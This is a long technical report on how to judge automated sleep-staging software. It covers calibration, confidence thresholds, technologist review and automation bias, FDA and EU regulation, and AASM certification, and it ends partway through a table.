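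Even with an AUC of 0.828, reviewers would check many epochs unnecessarily. If the scores of disputed and undisputed epochs follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 69% of the disputed epochs also flags 20% of the undisputed ones, and a threshold that catches 90% flags 48%.

A disputed epoch also differs from a software error. The likely errors are the epochs on which all five scorers chose one stage and the software chose another. This AUC doesn't measure how many of those a flag would catch.

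### Calibration

A program is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the epochs with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. To measure this, a validator groups the epochs by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Here is an invented night of 1,000 epochs:

| Confidence | Epochs | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
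|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 600 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Below 0.6 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of epochs:

ECE = 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.07

*StableSleep* (2025), which adapts a staging network to each new recording without human labels, reports an ECE of about 0.08 using one EEG channel. ECE doesn't show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident. The *StableSleep* network was somewhat underconfident in the middle of the confidence range, which only adds some extra review. The software in the invented night is overconfident above 0.9, where it matters most, and makes 60 errors there although its confidence implies only 30. A buyer should therefore ask for the accuracy at each level of confidence as well as the ECE.

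Good calibration doesn't guarantee that the software flags the right epochs. Song, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *COVER* that recalibrating a score without changing the order of the epochs leaves the same epochs at the bottom. Calibration therefore doesn't matter to a clinic that reviews the 200 least confident epochs of each night, but it does matter to one that reviews every epoch with confidence below 0.8, because poor calibration changes how many errors score above that threshold.

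### Confidence on unfamiliar patients

The five probabilities add up to 1, and none of them stands for "unlike anything in the training data". If a Parkinson's patient's waking rhythm has slowed until it resembles a healthy person's N1, the network may give N1 a probability of 0.95, because nearly every similar epoch in its training data was N1.

*Fully-automated sleep staging for Parkinson's disease and isolated REM sleep behavior disorder* compares U-Sleep before and after fine-tuning on patients with these disorders, counting only REM labels with a confidence above 0.8. Before fine-tuning, 91.6% of those labels matched the human scoring, and afterwards 95.6% did. The same confidence threshold can therefore correspond to different error rates, in this case 8.4% before fine-tuning and 4.4% after.

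Rescaling each recording by its own mean and spread can improve calibration slightly. In *Cross-Validation and Normalization in EEG Sleep Staging*, it lowered the ECE on ISRUC by 0.02. A threshold that the maker chose on its own test patients still needs to be checked on the clinic's patients.

### What a REM threshold gives up

Testing for REM sleep behavior disorder requires epochs that are correctly labeled REM. In the Parkinson's study, 85.3% of the fine-tuned model's REM labels were correct. Withholding labels with a confidence of 0.8 or less raised this to 95.6%, with a recall of 0.89. Of the 336 people, 323 (96%) still had at least five minutes of REM, the minimum for measuring muscle activity.

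The patients averaged about 125 REM epochs a night. A recall of 0.89 means keeping 111 of them and losing 14, or seven minutes, with about five false epochs also kept. At the original precision, 111 correct epochs would come with about 19 false ones. Raising the threshold to 0.9 increases precision to 0.98 but lowers recall to 0.86, which removes about three more false epochs and four more real ones.

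The real loss may be larger. The team left withheld epochs out of its confusion matrices and may have left them out of the 0.89 recall too. Suppose a patient has 100 REM epochs, and the model labels 65 as REM, labels eight as another stage and withholds 27. Recall on the 73 epochs it labels is 65 ÷ 73 = 0.89, but the model has correctly labeled only 65% of the patient's REM.

A confidence threshold also tends to withhold disturbed REM, because confidence was lower in epochs with arousals in every stage. That may be harmless, since guidelines recommend measuring muscle activity in typical REM without arousals, but the team says a direct comparison with manual selection is still needed. The remaining epochs aren't enough to calculate the REM total or REM latency for the sleep report, and a technologist needs to stage REM for the 13 people with under five minutes left.

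### Accepting half the night

Song and colleagues aimed to have the software accept as many epochs as possible while keeping errors among them to 5%, instead of setting a threshold. They used 39 recordings from 20 people in Sleep-EDF and a network that took one EEG channel as input, without neighboring epochs. Using the network's confidence alone, the software accepted an average of 31.5% of each person's epochs. Using a learned error score that also drew on a second model's output, it accepted 50.4%, with an error rate of 4.5%.

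Disagreement between the two models was, by itself, a poor guide to which epochs needed review. When each method accepted labels for 20,639 epochs, 2,284 of the accepted labels were wrong using disagreement, 1,467 using confidence, and 867 using a simple version of the learned score. The second model was a random forest, and it could be the one in error when it disagreed with the network.

With the best result, a technologist would review about 535 epochs per recording, and about 25 of the roughly 550 accepted epochs would be mislabeled. Nearly all the N1 would need review, because the software accepted only 19 of the 831 N1 epochs it had labeled correctly. Much of the review would therefore be of N1, the stage on which human scorers agree least. A stronger network that reads neighboring epochs should accept more.

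### Flagging whole nights

A clinic can also use the model's average confidence over a night to decide whether a technologist should review the whole night. In the Parkinson's study, average confidence explained 40% of the variation in kappa between nights. A formula based on confidence and a few other variables predicted a night's kappa with an average error of 0.052. This is a modest improvement over guessing the average kappa for every night, which would give an error of about 0.07.

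If confidence and kappa both follow bell curves, a relationship of this strength means that reviewing the tenth of nights with the lowest confidence would catch about 41% of the tenth with the lowest kappa, and reviewing the lowest fifth would catch about 63%. Confidence can therefore help a clinic decide which nights to review first, but high confidence is a weak reason to skip reviewing a night.

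### Technologists working with software

The most common arrangement is for a technologist to correct a complete draft. Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman (2022), in *Computer-assisted analysis of polysomnographic recordings improves inter-scorer associated agreement and scoring times*, had 12 technologists from one Dutch center score 20 recordings, five for each of four tasks. They first scored by hand and at least four months later corrected the software's draft of the same recordings. Correcting was faster in every task, from 1.26 times for arousals to 2.41 times for leg movements. Kappa between technologists rose in every task too:

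| Task | By hand | Correcting a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep stages | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Leg movements | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Breathing events | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Arousals | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Manual scoring always came first, so practice may explain some of the time saved, although four months of other work makes that less likely.

Other systems flag uncertain epochs for review. Liang, Shih and colleagues (2019), in *Development of a human-computer collaborative sleep scoring system for polysomnography recordings*, proposed having experts rescore only the epochs with low reliability. A clinical trial, *Auditory deep sleep stimulation in older adults at home*, used this method to stage sleep. Boira and colleagues report that Somnolyzer now shows its confidence in traffic-light colors.

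*An optimized framework for processing multicentric polysomnographic data incorporating expert human oversight* (Holm, Jouan and colleagues, 2024) describes software that leaves gaps in the hypnogram wherever the sleep stage is uncertain. Three technologists scored home recordings with and without this help. It saved up to 65 minutes and raised kappa by at most 0.17, but these are the best results from a very small group. The team had adjusted the uncertainty threshold on a technologist's advice to avoid too many gaps, so the threshold was based on workload, with no stated limit on missed errors.

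Better agreement between technologists is weak evidence of better scoring, because people who start from the same software-generated draft will agree more even where the draft is wrong. In *A Clinical Decision Support System for Sleep Staging Tasks*, kappa between technologists was 0.35 without the software's predictions and 0.77 with them. Such a rise could come partly from shared mistakes, and nobody can tell how much from the kappa values alone. A study of assisted scoring therefore needs reference scores from people who never saw the software's output.

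### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's label without checking it properly. The most direct evidence from sleep scoring is an experiment by Holm, Óskarsson and colleagues (2025), in *World of ScoreCraft*. Sixteen technologists staged one hour of sleep that two sets of equipment had recorded at the same time: a standard PSG and a simpler set that patients attach themselves. They scored each recording twice, at least a week apart, once with a suggested stage on half of the epochs and once without. The team deliberately made some suggestions wrong. This is how often the technologists matched the reference:

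| | Standard PSG | Self-applied PSG |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 85.4% | 81.5% |
| Correct suggestion | 90.8% | 88.0% |
| Wrong suggestion | 82.1% | 74.2% |

Wrong suggestions harmed scoring more on the self-applied recordings, a type most of the technologists had never scored before. Software may therefore mislead people most on unusual signals, where it is also more likely to be wrong.

The table probably overstates both effects. All the suggestions came from one technologist's scoring, and many of the wrong ones were on epochs where that person disagreed with the majority. Those epochs were probably hard, so accuracy on them would have been below average even without suggestions. Comparing whole sessions avoids this problem. Suggestions made no significant difference on the standard PSG, but they lowered accuracy on the self-applied PSG from 81.5% to 78.3%. About 42% of those suggestions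 were wrong, a far higher error rate than that of good staging software.

The suggestions were labelled as human or AI, although a person made all of them. The label made no significant difference to accuracy. This suggests technologists don't defer to software more than to a colleague, but it doesn't show that they check suggestions from either one carefully.

The suggestions saved no time in the experiment either, as technologists took about 0.1 seconds longer per epoch in sessions with them. The team estimated a saving of 17 minutes per recording by comparing correct suggestions with wrong ones, but the relevant comparison is with no suggestions.

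The experiment covered one clean hour of sleep and displayed no confidence scores. It can't show whether technologists become careless over months of use, or whether they stop looking at epochs the software hasn't flagged.

### Comparing the review designs

The invented night of 1,000 epochs can be roughly compared with the results for standard PSG. The software makes 205 errors on that night, 60 of them with a confidence above 0.9. In the experiment, technologists chose the reference stage on 82.1% of epochs where the suggestion was wrong and a different stage on 9.2% of epochs where it was correct. They took about two seconds per epoch.

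| What the technologist reviews | Hours per 100 nights | Epochs per night that differ from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 205 |
| Epochs below 0.6 | 6 | 178 |
| Epochs below 0.9 | 22 | 109 |
| Every epoch | 56 | 110 |
| Every epoch, on the least confident fifth of nights | 11 | 110 on reviewed nights, about 205 on the rest |

Reviewing the 600 most confident epochs doesn't improve accuracy here, because the technologist corrects about 49 errors and introduces about 50. In practice, technologists probably change correct labels less often on easy epochs, so full review should do somewhat better. Flagged review will also save less time than the table suggests, because a technologist has to look at neighboring epochs to stage a flagged one.

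Choo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with commercial software. Thorough review of the staging added little, but thorough review of arousals, hypopneas and types of apnea improved the results. A clinic that saves time on staging should probably spend some of it reviewing these events, since breathing events caused most of the AHI disagreement in the Istanbul study.

### Confident mistakes

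The designs aren't equally safe just because their error totals match. A technologist's mistakes tend to be scattered, but the 60 errors above 0.9 come from one program and may recur in every patient with the same unusual signal. Nobody sees these errors if the technologist reviews only flagged epochs.

Using several networks only partly solves this problem. Networks trained on the same recordings and human labels can make the same mistake, as SOMNUS's networks did in Bern, leaving no disagreement to detect. Those networks also agreed with one another more than the human scorers did, with average agreement scores of 0.94 and 0.89 in the healthy sleepers.

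A validator can measure the errors that flagging misses, because the test nights already have a human scoring for every epoch. The useful measures are the number and timing of errors among each patient's unflagged epochs. In the earlier example, scoring 18 epochs of sleep as wake moved a patient from mild to moderate apnea. If the software gave each of those epochs a 0.95 probability of wake, no practical threshold would flag them. The validator should therefore correct only the flagged epochs, recalculate the AHI and count the patients still in the wrong severity class.

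## What regulators require before sale

Most clinics buy autoscoring software rather than build it, and the maker has already shown some test results to a regulator. Anyone can read a summary of those results in the United States, but in Europe a buyer usually has to ask the maker for them.

### Clearance by comparison with an older product

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats autoscoring software as a Class II medical device, the middle of three risk classes. The software falls under the regulation for electroencephalographs (21 CFR 882.1400) and has the product code OLZ. Innolitics, a firm that republishes FDA records, counts 36 cleared devices in *OLZ · Automatic Event Detection Software For Polysomnograph With Electroencephalograph*.

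Most Class II devices reach the market through section 510(k) of the US device law. The maker must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and differences in technology must not raise new questions of safety or effectiveness. Regulators therefore compare the new product's results with the predicate's instead of requiring a fixed minimum kappa.

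The amount of evidence a product needs depends on what it does. In August 2026, the FDA cleared Report Studio, a Beacon Biosignals viewer in which people score sleep by hand, without relying on clinical data (FDA, 2026). Beacon had to supply a test on 100 patients for SleepStageML, which assigns sleep stages automatically.

A device cleared by comparison with an earlier device, its predicate, can become the predicate for a later one. SOMNUM 3.0, from the Korean company HoneyNaps, relies on SOMNUM 1.1.2 from 2023, which relied on the first version of EnsoSleep, cleared in 2017. The 2021 version of EnsoSleep, whose summary Innolitics reproduces, also relied on the 2017 version. EnsoData, which makes EnsoSleep, required the 2021 version to score no more than ten points below its predicate on each measure. If two successive products each used that margin, the second could score twenty points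 below the original predicate and still pass.

In practice, agreement has mostly risen. EnsoSleep matched the human majority on 78% of epochs in 2017 and on 87% of adults' epochs in 2021, although agreement on N1 fell from 41% to 37%. The margin was not applied strictly. In teenagers, the 2021 version's sensitivity for an AHI of 10 or more was 12.6 points below the predicate's, yet the summary lists all 26 experiments as passed.

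### What three summaries report

For each stage, the summaries give "positive agreement", another name for recall. In all three tests below, three technologists scored every night, and the stage chosen by the majority was the reference.

| | EnsoSleep (2021) | SleepStageML (2024) | SOMNUM 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test recordings | 100 adults, 47 teenagers | 100 adults | 100 adults |
| Origin | Five laboratories | Three clinical sources | Four US sleep centers |
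| Epochs with no majority | 3.1% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| Wake | 93.5% | 88.9% | 93.6% |
| N1 | 37.0% | 58.4% | 81.4% |
| N2 | 88.3% | 79.8% | 93.7% |
| N3 | 80.0% | 93.0% | 87.9% |
| REM | 90.9% | 93.1% | 89.8% |

The EnsoSleep stage figures are for the adults. The products can't be ranked from this table, because each was tested on different patients and against different scorers. The equivalence argument has the same problem. FDA accepted SleepStageML after a comparison with published figures for an older product, Sleep Profiler, from 43 other people. N3 made up 15% of the epochs in the older test and 7% in the new one. A difference of several points between two such tests may come from the patients alone.

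The SleepStageML test has the clearest design of the three. Beacon drew recordings at random from three sources, with 25 patients in each of the four apnea severity classes. Each recording had to include all the EEG channels that AASM recommends, have a sampling rate of 128 to 512 Hz, and last 4 to 24 hours. These conditions exclude patients who go home after three hours and nights when an electrode fails.

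None of this establishes that the test patients were new to the software. SOMNUM's summary, published by FDA (2026), says that the technologists worked without seeing the software's output, but not whether the test patients were kept out of training. The recordings came from STAGES, part of the National Sleep Research Resource, which also supplied the training data for SOMNUS. The account of SleepStageML's test doesn't say whether its three sources also supplied training data, and according to Innolitics, the EnsoSleep document doesn't describe the training set. FDA reviewers see more than the public summary contains, so the makers may well have answered the question privately, but a buyer still has to ask them.

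### Checking the figures

SOMNUM's 81.4% for N1 is high compared with human scorers in the AASM quality program, who chose N1 on only 63% of the epochs that the majority called N1. According to the summary, the results may be optimistic because they leave out the 1,938 epochs without a majority, 56% of which involved N1. Judging by the width of the confidence interval, the test had about 9,000 N1 epochs. If all the roughly 1,090 excluded epochs involving N1 were counted as misses, the figure would fall to about 73%, still well above 63%.

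The comparison printed beside it also seems to mix recall with precision, which can differ widely for a stage as rare as N1. SOMNUM's percentages add up to 100 along the rows of the table, while those of the older results add up to 100 down the columns.

The confidence intervals are also hard to compare, because the companies seem to have calculated them differently. For N1, EnsoSleep's runs from 35.6% to 38.5% and SleepStageML's from 54.2% to 62.4%, though the two tests had the same number of adults and similar numbers of N1 epochs. Treating each epoch as an independent trial gives ±1.4 points for EnsoSleep, which almost exactly matches the summary. SleepStageML's interval is nearly three times as wide as that method would give, so Beacon probably resampled whole patients, which is the correct approach. SOMNUM's intervals, like EnsoSleep's, are consistent with treating epochs as independent.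 EnsoData based some of its claims of statistically significant improvement on intervals that were too narrow.

For the apnea diagnosis, the summaries count patients, which is better. SOMNUM's sensitivity and specificity imply that 58 of its 100 patients had an AHI of 15 or more and that it misclassified two patients at that threshold. EnsoSleep misclassified five of 100. With two errors in 100, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 7%. SOMNUM also missed none of the 79 patients with an AHI of 5 or more, and its summary gives the interval for sensitivity as 100% to 100%. The interval has no width because the bootstrap can't produce an error that the sample doesn't contain. The true miss rate could be almost 4%.

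EnsoData set a loose pass mark for total sleep time. The Bland-Altman limits had to stay within 90 minutes, and the adult result was −57 to +58 minutes. Software could meet this criterion and still underestimate some patients' sleep by 80 minutes, enough to raise the AHI from 12 to 15 in the earlier example. SOMNUM's limits were far tighter, at −6 to +18 minutes, which makes the unanswered question about training data more pressing.

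Overall agreement can be high even when a program misses many events, if those events are rare. Sleep Review's *FDA Clears AI Software for Subtype-Specific Sleep Apnea Classification* (2026) reports that SOMNUM 3.0 reached more than 97% overall agreement on breathing events. For hypopneas, the summary gives 98.6% overall agreement but 81.7% positive agreement. Those figures imply that only about 4% of epochs contained a hypopnea, so a program that never marked one would have reached about 96% overall agreement. Positive agreement for the other breathing events was between 76% and 86%.

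### When the predicate becomes the reference

Some makers have tested their software without a human reference. Cadwell compared its program Hypnos with EnsoSleep's unedited scoring of the same recordings and counted how often the two programs agreed. The summary published by FDA (2025) covers 42,972 epochs, or about 48 nights. NEAT, a sleep stager from Neurosom, also used EnsoSleep as its benchmark, according to Innolitics.

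Unlike the other tests, this design compares both products on the same nights. But it treats EnsoSleep's scoring as correct, so Hypnos scores higher when it repeats EnsoSleep's mistakes. EnsoSleep found 66% of the hypopneas that a majority of human scorers had marked in adults, so a perfect copy would show 100% agreement with it and still miss a third of them. Cadwell reports 89% agreement on hypopneas with a 95% confidence interval of 94.5% to 97.5%, which must be a misprint because the interval doesn't contain the estimate. Its results cover breathing, oxygen, heart rate and limb movements, but not sleep stages or arousals, although the product scores both.

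The earlier SOMNUM clearance shows how flexible the comparison can be. FDA (2023) published the results for version 1.1.2, which HoneyNaps had tested on 48 people. The target for AHI errors, taken from earlier results, was −20 to +7 events per hour, and SOMNUM's limits were −7 to +18. HoneyNaps argued that its largest error (18) was smaller than the largest the target allowed (20). That is true, but SOMNUM's errors were skewed in the opposite direction, so a patient near a diagnostic cut-off could be misdiagnosed in the opposite way. HoneyNaps made a similar argument for sleep latency and N3.

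The FDA did limit what that version could do. It reported breathing events without separating apneas from hypopneas, a physician had to score them by hand, and its indications for use warned against basing management decisions on the output. The FDA removed those restrictions for version 3.0 three years later, after the test on 100 recordings.

### Is the AASM's criticism fair?

According to AASM's *Autoscoring Certification Program*, 510(k) applications often rely on the manufacturers' own tests, some of which use few recordings, "routine cases" or bench tests in place of clinical data. Before its pilot program, AASM also described FDA's accuracy requirements as not very stringent. AASM has a stake in this criticism because it offers its own certification.

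Sample sizes in the clearance summaries vary widely. SOMNUM's first clearance rested on 48 people and EnsoSleep's on 72. According to Innolitics, the 2020 clearance of Philips's Sleepware G3, which includes Somnolyzer, drew on four clinical studies with 1,204 recordings. A hundred patients, now a common number, are enough for a usable average, and AASM's own test has just over 140 recordings.

The complaint about routine cases is stronger, although the samples weren't entirely routine. SleepStageML's sample deliberately included many people with severe apnea, and AASM's *Beacon Biosignals receives FDA clearance for sleep staging software* reports that the dataset included people with neurologic and psychiatric disease, but the summary gives no separate results for them. SOMNUM's 100 adults had an average age of about 48, and if their ages followed a bell curve, only two or three were over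 75. Its summary describes the mix of sex, age and body mass index and concludes that the results generalize, but doesn't give agreement for any of those groups. None of these documents reports how well the software scores sleep in people with Parkinson's.

The criticism about bench testing is the weakest. HoneyNaps filed its 2023 results under "Non-clinical test", but they came from overnight recordings of 48 people. The criticism applies better to Hypnos, which was compared with another program.

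One argument for the present system is that the software only assists technologists, who themselves disagree with one another on about one epoch in five. The definition of the OLZ code, quoted in RegDataLab's *510(k) K210034*, makes all output subject to verification. Requiring a trial of patient outcomes would cost far more and would have kept useful products off the market for years, whereas EnsoSleep's 2021 clearance took 161 days. FDA also narrows claims where the evidence is limited. For example, central apneas scored by EnsoSleep need manual review, and Hypnos may score automatically only in adults. The published summaries also made it possible to find every weakness described above.

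This defense depends heavily on the human review, but the tests in all of these summaries measured the software alone, not how often a technologist working with it catches its errors. In the experiment with deliberately wrong suggestions, technologists missed some of them. Clearance is reasonable evidence that a product performs about as well as others on sale, but weak evidence of how it will perform on a particular clinic's patients. In its letters to makers, FDA claims only equivalence.

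### FDA guidance on data and subgroups

FDA addressed several of these gaps in its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. FDA asks makers to explain where their training and test data came from and how they kept the two independent. It also asks for results in relevant subgroups, such as sex, age, race and ethnicity, with a measure of uncertainty, and suggests a "model card", a short standard description of the model for users. These recommendations don't bind makers and could change in the final version, which FDA may have issued by late 2026.

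The SOMNUM 3.0 summary appeared more than a year after the draft. It lists the four test sites and describes the patients and the excluded epochs, but it has no subgroup results and no statement on whether the test data were independent of the training data.

The international principles of good machine learning practice cover similar topics more briefly. FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten of them in 2021, and the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, issued its own version in January 2025. Under one principle, training and test data should be independent, with patients, data acquisition and sites considered as possible sources of dependence. By that standard, a test on held-out subjects from the training hospital is only partly independent. Other principles include using test data that represent the intended patients, basing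 the reference standard on the best available methods, testing under clinically relevant conditions, considering the performance of the human and the model together, and monitoring after release. The principles contain no numerical thresholds and have no legal force of their own.

### Updating a cleared product

A manufacturer that retrains its network may need a new 510(k). Since the law changed in 2022, it can instead ask FDA to authorize a predetermined change control plan in advance. Under FDA's December 2024 guidance, the plan contains the planned modifications, the protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. SleepStageML was the first sleep device cleared with such a plan, and FDA authorized a second in December 2024 for Beacon's Dreem 3S headband, according to AASM's *FDA authorizes Dreem 3S algorithm updates*.

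Beacon's plan for SleepStageML allows four kinds of change. It may retrain the network, even with a different architecture within limits on size and type. It may also change the filtering of the signals, the way probabilities become stages, and the check that rejects poor recordings. Each new version has to pass these tests against a human consensus:

- Agreement on each stage must be non-inferior to both the original SleepStageML and Sleep Profiler, on full nights, on two-hour segments and on recordings with the minimum set of EEG channels.
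- Agreement across all five stages must be non-inferior to the best of the versions released so far.
- If the signal check changes, the share of recordings that humans can score and the software can't analyze must stay below a fixed threshold.

The second rule prevents much of the gradual decline that a chain of predicates allows, because a slightly worse version doesn't become the new standard for comparison. But the rule applies only to the overall figure. If version two detected far more N1 than the original and version three lost that gain, version three could still pass, because N1 made up under 5% of the epochs in the original test. The summary also omits the non-inferiority margins and whether each version will be tested on new patients. Testing successive versions on the same 100 people would gradually turn their recordings into tuning data, the last of the leaks described earlier.

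Beacon promises to notify clinical users of each release and its updated performance. Clinics send their recordings to Beacon for sleep staging, so they may be unable to return to an earlier version of the software. A clinic that has tested one version therefore needs to know, before it buys, how far in advance Beacon will announce the next.

### Risk management and software life cycle

Two international standards govern how makers work in both the United States and Europe. ISO 14971 covers risk management and formalizes the hazard table described earlier. The maker of a sleep scorer has to identify hazards such as a false early REM period, estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, reduce the risk, verify that the measure works, judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep collecting information after sale. IEC 62304 covers the software life cycle. It requires written requirements,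 a documented design, tests at several levels, version control and a process for handling faults, with stricter demands where a failure could do more harm. For a sleep scorer, version control should include the trained weights and the signal preparation, because changing either can change the hypnogram. Cadwell states that it followed both standards for Hypnos. Neither standard sets a minimum accuracy, so a maker can comply with both and still sell software that stages N3 poorly.

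### The European route

The European Union, which has no equivalent of the 510(k), regulates this software under its Medical Device Regulation (2017/745). Rule 11 puts software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions in Class IIa or higher, and in Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health. Software that scores sleep for suspected apnea fits best in Class IIa. For Class IIa and above, a notified body (a private organization designated by a national authority) must assess the maker before the product can carry the CE mark.

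The maker also has to write a clinical evaluation. EU guidance for software divides it into three questions: whether the output has an accepted link to the patient's condition, whether the software computes it correctly, and whether the result is useful in the intended patients. The first is easy to answer for a sleep scorer, since doctors already use sleep stages and the AHI. The second needs tests like those in the FDA summaries, and the third needs evidence from patients like those the software will score. A maker may cite data from an equivalent device, but it must show technical and clinical equivalence and have sufficient access to that device's data. As written, these requirements are harder to meet than matching a competitor's published percentages.

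The result is also harder for a buyer to examine, because the regulation requires a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and Class III devices. A European clinic therefore has to ask for the test report, and may find that the FDA summary of the same product is the most detailed document available.

The AI Act (2024/1689) adds requirements to those of the device regulation. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is itself a medical device that needs a notified body's assessment, as Class IIa sleep scorers that use machine learning do. The maker must manage risks, use relevant and sufficiently representative training and test data, keep technical documentation and logs, tell users how accurate the system is, and design it so that people can oversee it. The notified body checks compliance with both regulations together.

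The act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2, 2028, and a month later it proposed changes to the device regulation, including how software is classified. The 2024 version may therefore be out of date, and the current consolidated text is a safer source for the date. Under the 2024 transitional rules, products already on sale when the duties begin are covered only if their design later changes significantly, so a clinic could use an older sleep scorer for years without these protections.

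The act also requires hospitals that use high-risk systems to follow the maker's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training, and monitor how the system performs. Under the article on human oversight, the people in charge must be able to stay aware of automation bias. If a technologist accepted a full night's scoring after a glance at the summary page, that would be hard to reconcile with this requirement.

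## Independent tests of finished software

The results behind a clearance or a CE mark normally come from tests that the maker designed. The maker chose the recordings, the scorers, the nights to exclude and the pass mark, and only the maker knew which recordings were used for training. Even an honest maker can make each of these choices slightly in its own favor, and buyers rarely hear about a test that went badly. An independent test removes most of this influence if it uses recordings that the maker has never had.

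### The AASM certificate

The most formal independent test is the AASM's certification program, which began in 2023 as a pilot for adult sleep staging only and used private recordings that experts had scored. Makers can't download these recordings for training, so the program largely rules out the possibility that software was trained on its test data. The FDA summaries don't rule this out.

AASM's *Autoscoring Certification* describes the pilot test, which used over 100 recordings from several institutions and a panel of nine technologists and two physicians. The certificate lasted two years. Philips earned the first one, for Sleepware G3 with Somnolyzer v4.0.2.0. EnsoData (2024) announced a staging certificate for EnsoSleep that May. AASM lists SOMNOmedics (DOMINO 3.0) as the third participant but doesn't say whether it passed.

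In 2025, Penzel and Salanitro objected that the certificate did not cover breathing events, which directly influence diagnosis and treatment. AASM's full program, open since April 2026, tests breathing events as well as sleep stages, arousals and leg movements, and a maker can apply for all four or any one. The test set has over 140 adult studies from accredited sleep centers, and a panel of 14 registered technologists sets the benchmark. Certificates last three years. EnsoSleep v8.3 received the first full certificate in October 2026 and is the only product that AASM lists as currently certified. The two-year pilot certificates of Philips and EnsoData would have run out by mid-2026.

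AASM says that certified software performs comparably to manual scoring. It doesn't publish the pass marks or the scores, and takes questions about its standards by email. A buyer therefore can't tell whether a product passed easily or narrowly, or which of two certified products scored higher.

The pass marks matter because "comparable to manual scoring" can mean several things. How a tester uses a panel's scorings can greatly change kappa, as it did for Somnolyzer in the study by Bakker and colleagues. AASM doesn't say how it combines the scorings of its 14 technologists, or whether each of them scored every study. Having them all do so would have taken over 2,900 hours, at 1.5 hours a study.

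Human scorers also agree with each other much less on some measures than on others, so matching human agreement is a weaker standard for those measures. In the Istanbul hospital study by Azaklı Yazıcı and colleagues, the two human scorers had an intraclass correlation of 0.97 on the AHI but only 0.22 on the number of arousals per hour. Software that matches human agreement on arousals may therefore still measure them poorly. A buyer should ask AASM or the vendor for the standards, the score in each domain and the agreement among the technologists.

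### Patients and versions outside the certificate

The program tests software only on adults, so a certificate is not evidence that the software works for children. It also uses only recordings made in a sleep laboratory. *Agreement between automated and manual scoring*, by Khadadah and colleagues, found that software undercounted hypopneas in home tests. Across 1,026 patients, the software averaged 23.5 breathing events per hour, while human scorers averaged 29.7. A clinic can't assume that software certified on laboratory recordings avoids this problem at home.

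The certificate names a software version, so a clinic needs to check which version it is running. The pilot tested EnsoSleep v6.26.0, and the full program tested v8.3. If EnsoData releases a retrained network in 2027, the v8.3 certificate will still run until October 2029 but will provide no evidence about the new network.

A clinic's patients may also differ from those in AASM's test set. With 140 patients and the 8-point spread between patients assumed earlier, the test would estimate average accuracy to within about 1.3 points, but its estimates for small groups would be much less precise. If 5% of the patients had Parkinson's disease, the test would include only seven of them, too few to rule out frequent serious errors. AASM hasn't published the mix of illnesses in its test set.

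The lack of a certificate is weak evidence against a product, because certification is voluntary and only companies that operate in the United States and have an FDA clearance or a pending application can apply. Penzel and Salanitro point out that without a certificate it is harder to tell whether a poor local result comes from the software or from the setting.

### Two small tests by makers

Company-run tests vary widely in how well they guard against the company's influence. Medibio makes STAGER, a program that stages sleep from EEG alone. In *Enhanced sleep staging with artificial intelligence* (Grassi, Daccò and colleagues, 2023), Medibio staff validated it on 40 consecutive recordings from three Minnesota clinics that had supplied no training data. Three technicians staged every recording. A later paper from the same group, *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and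 odds ratio product* (Defillo, Grassi and colleagues, 2025), gives the main result as 83.8% agreement with the technicians' majority (95% confidence interval 82.3% to 85%) and a kappa of 0.78. Agreement on N1 was 51%.

Consecutive recordings from new clinics are a good choice because the company can't pick the easy nights. Leaving out epochs where no majority of technicians agreed on a stage can make the software look more accurate than it is, so Grassi and colleagues compared STAGER with each technician separately on every epoch. They then compared those results with the technicians' agreement with one another.

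However, all three technicians worked at the center that had supplied half the recordings, so they may have shared scoring habits. None of the 40 patients had severe apnea, although all had come to the clinic with suspected apnea. The study included only full-night recordings longer than six hours, which probably excluded many severe cases because US laboratories often start such patients on CPAP partway through the night. The 83.8% therefore doesn't apply to patients with the most disrupted sleep.

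Waveband, formerly Dreem 3, is a headband from Beacon Biosignals that records EEG through dry electrodes and stages sleep automatically. In *Multicenter evaluation of the Waveband system for automated sleep assessment* (Frati Savietto, Guillot and colleagues, 2026), people with insomnia symptoms wore it during a laboratory PSG. Seven of the 11 authors worked for Beacon, which used the results to obtain FDA clearance, but the design limited the company's freedom. Beacon had fixed the algorithm beforehand and used no data from the two study sites to train it. An independent statistician carried out an analysis plan written before the study, under which the lower end of the confidence interval for overall agreement had to exceed 80% for the device to pass.

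Waveband passed with 85.6% agreement (interval 83.9% to 87.3%), based on 38 of the 44 people who completed a night. The team excluded one person with moderate or severe apnea, one whose PSG failed, and four (9%) whose headband fitted badly or recorded poorly. A clinic would have to repeat those four people's nights. Technologists placed the headbands, although patients are meant to put them on themselves. Beacon tested self-placement separately.

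After submitting the results to the FDA, the team added three more scorers and compared Waveband and each scorer with the consensus of the other five. Waveband averaged 87.3% and the human scorers 85.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Waveband's estimates of minutes in N1, N3 and REM were much less reliable, with intraclass correlations between 0.65 and 0.73. The study excluded people with a history of sleep apnea, narcolepsy or neurological disease, so it supports little beyond measuring how long people with insomnia symptoms sleep.

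### YASA on normal and short nights

YASA is a free, open-source program that many researchers use to stage sleep. In *YASA automated sleep staging performance across seven nights of normal sleep*, Chen, Pruett and Scullin (2026) independently tested it at Baylor University. They recorded 75 healthy people aged 18 to 29 for up to seven nights each: one to get used to the laboratory, three with nine hours in bed and three with five and a half. One technician with over ten years' experience staged all 483 nights.

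| | Normal nights | Restricted nights |
|---|---|---|
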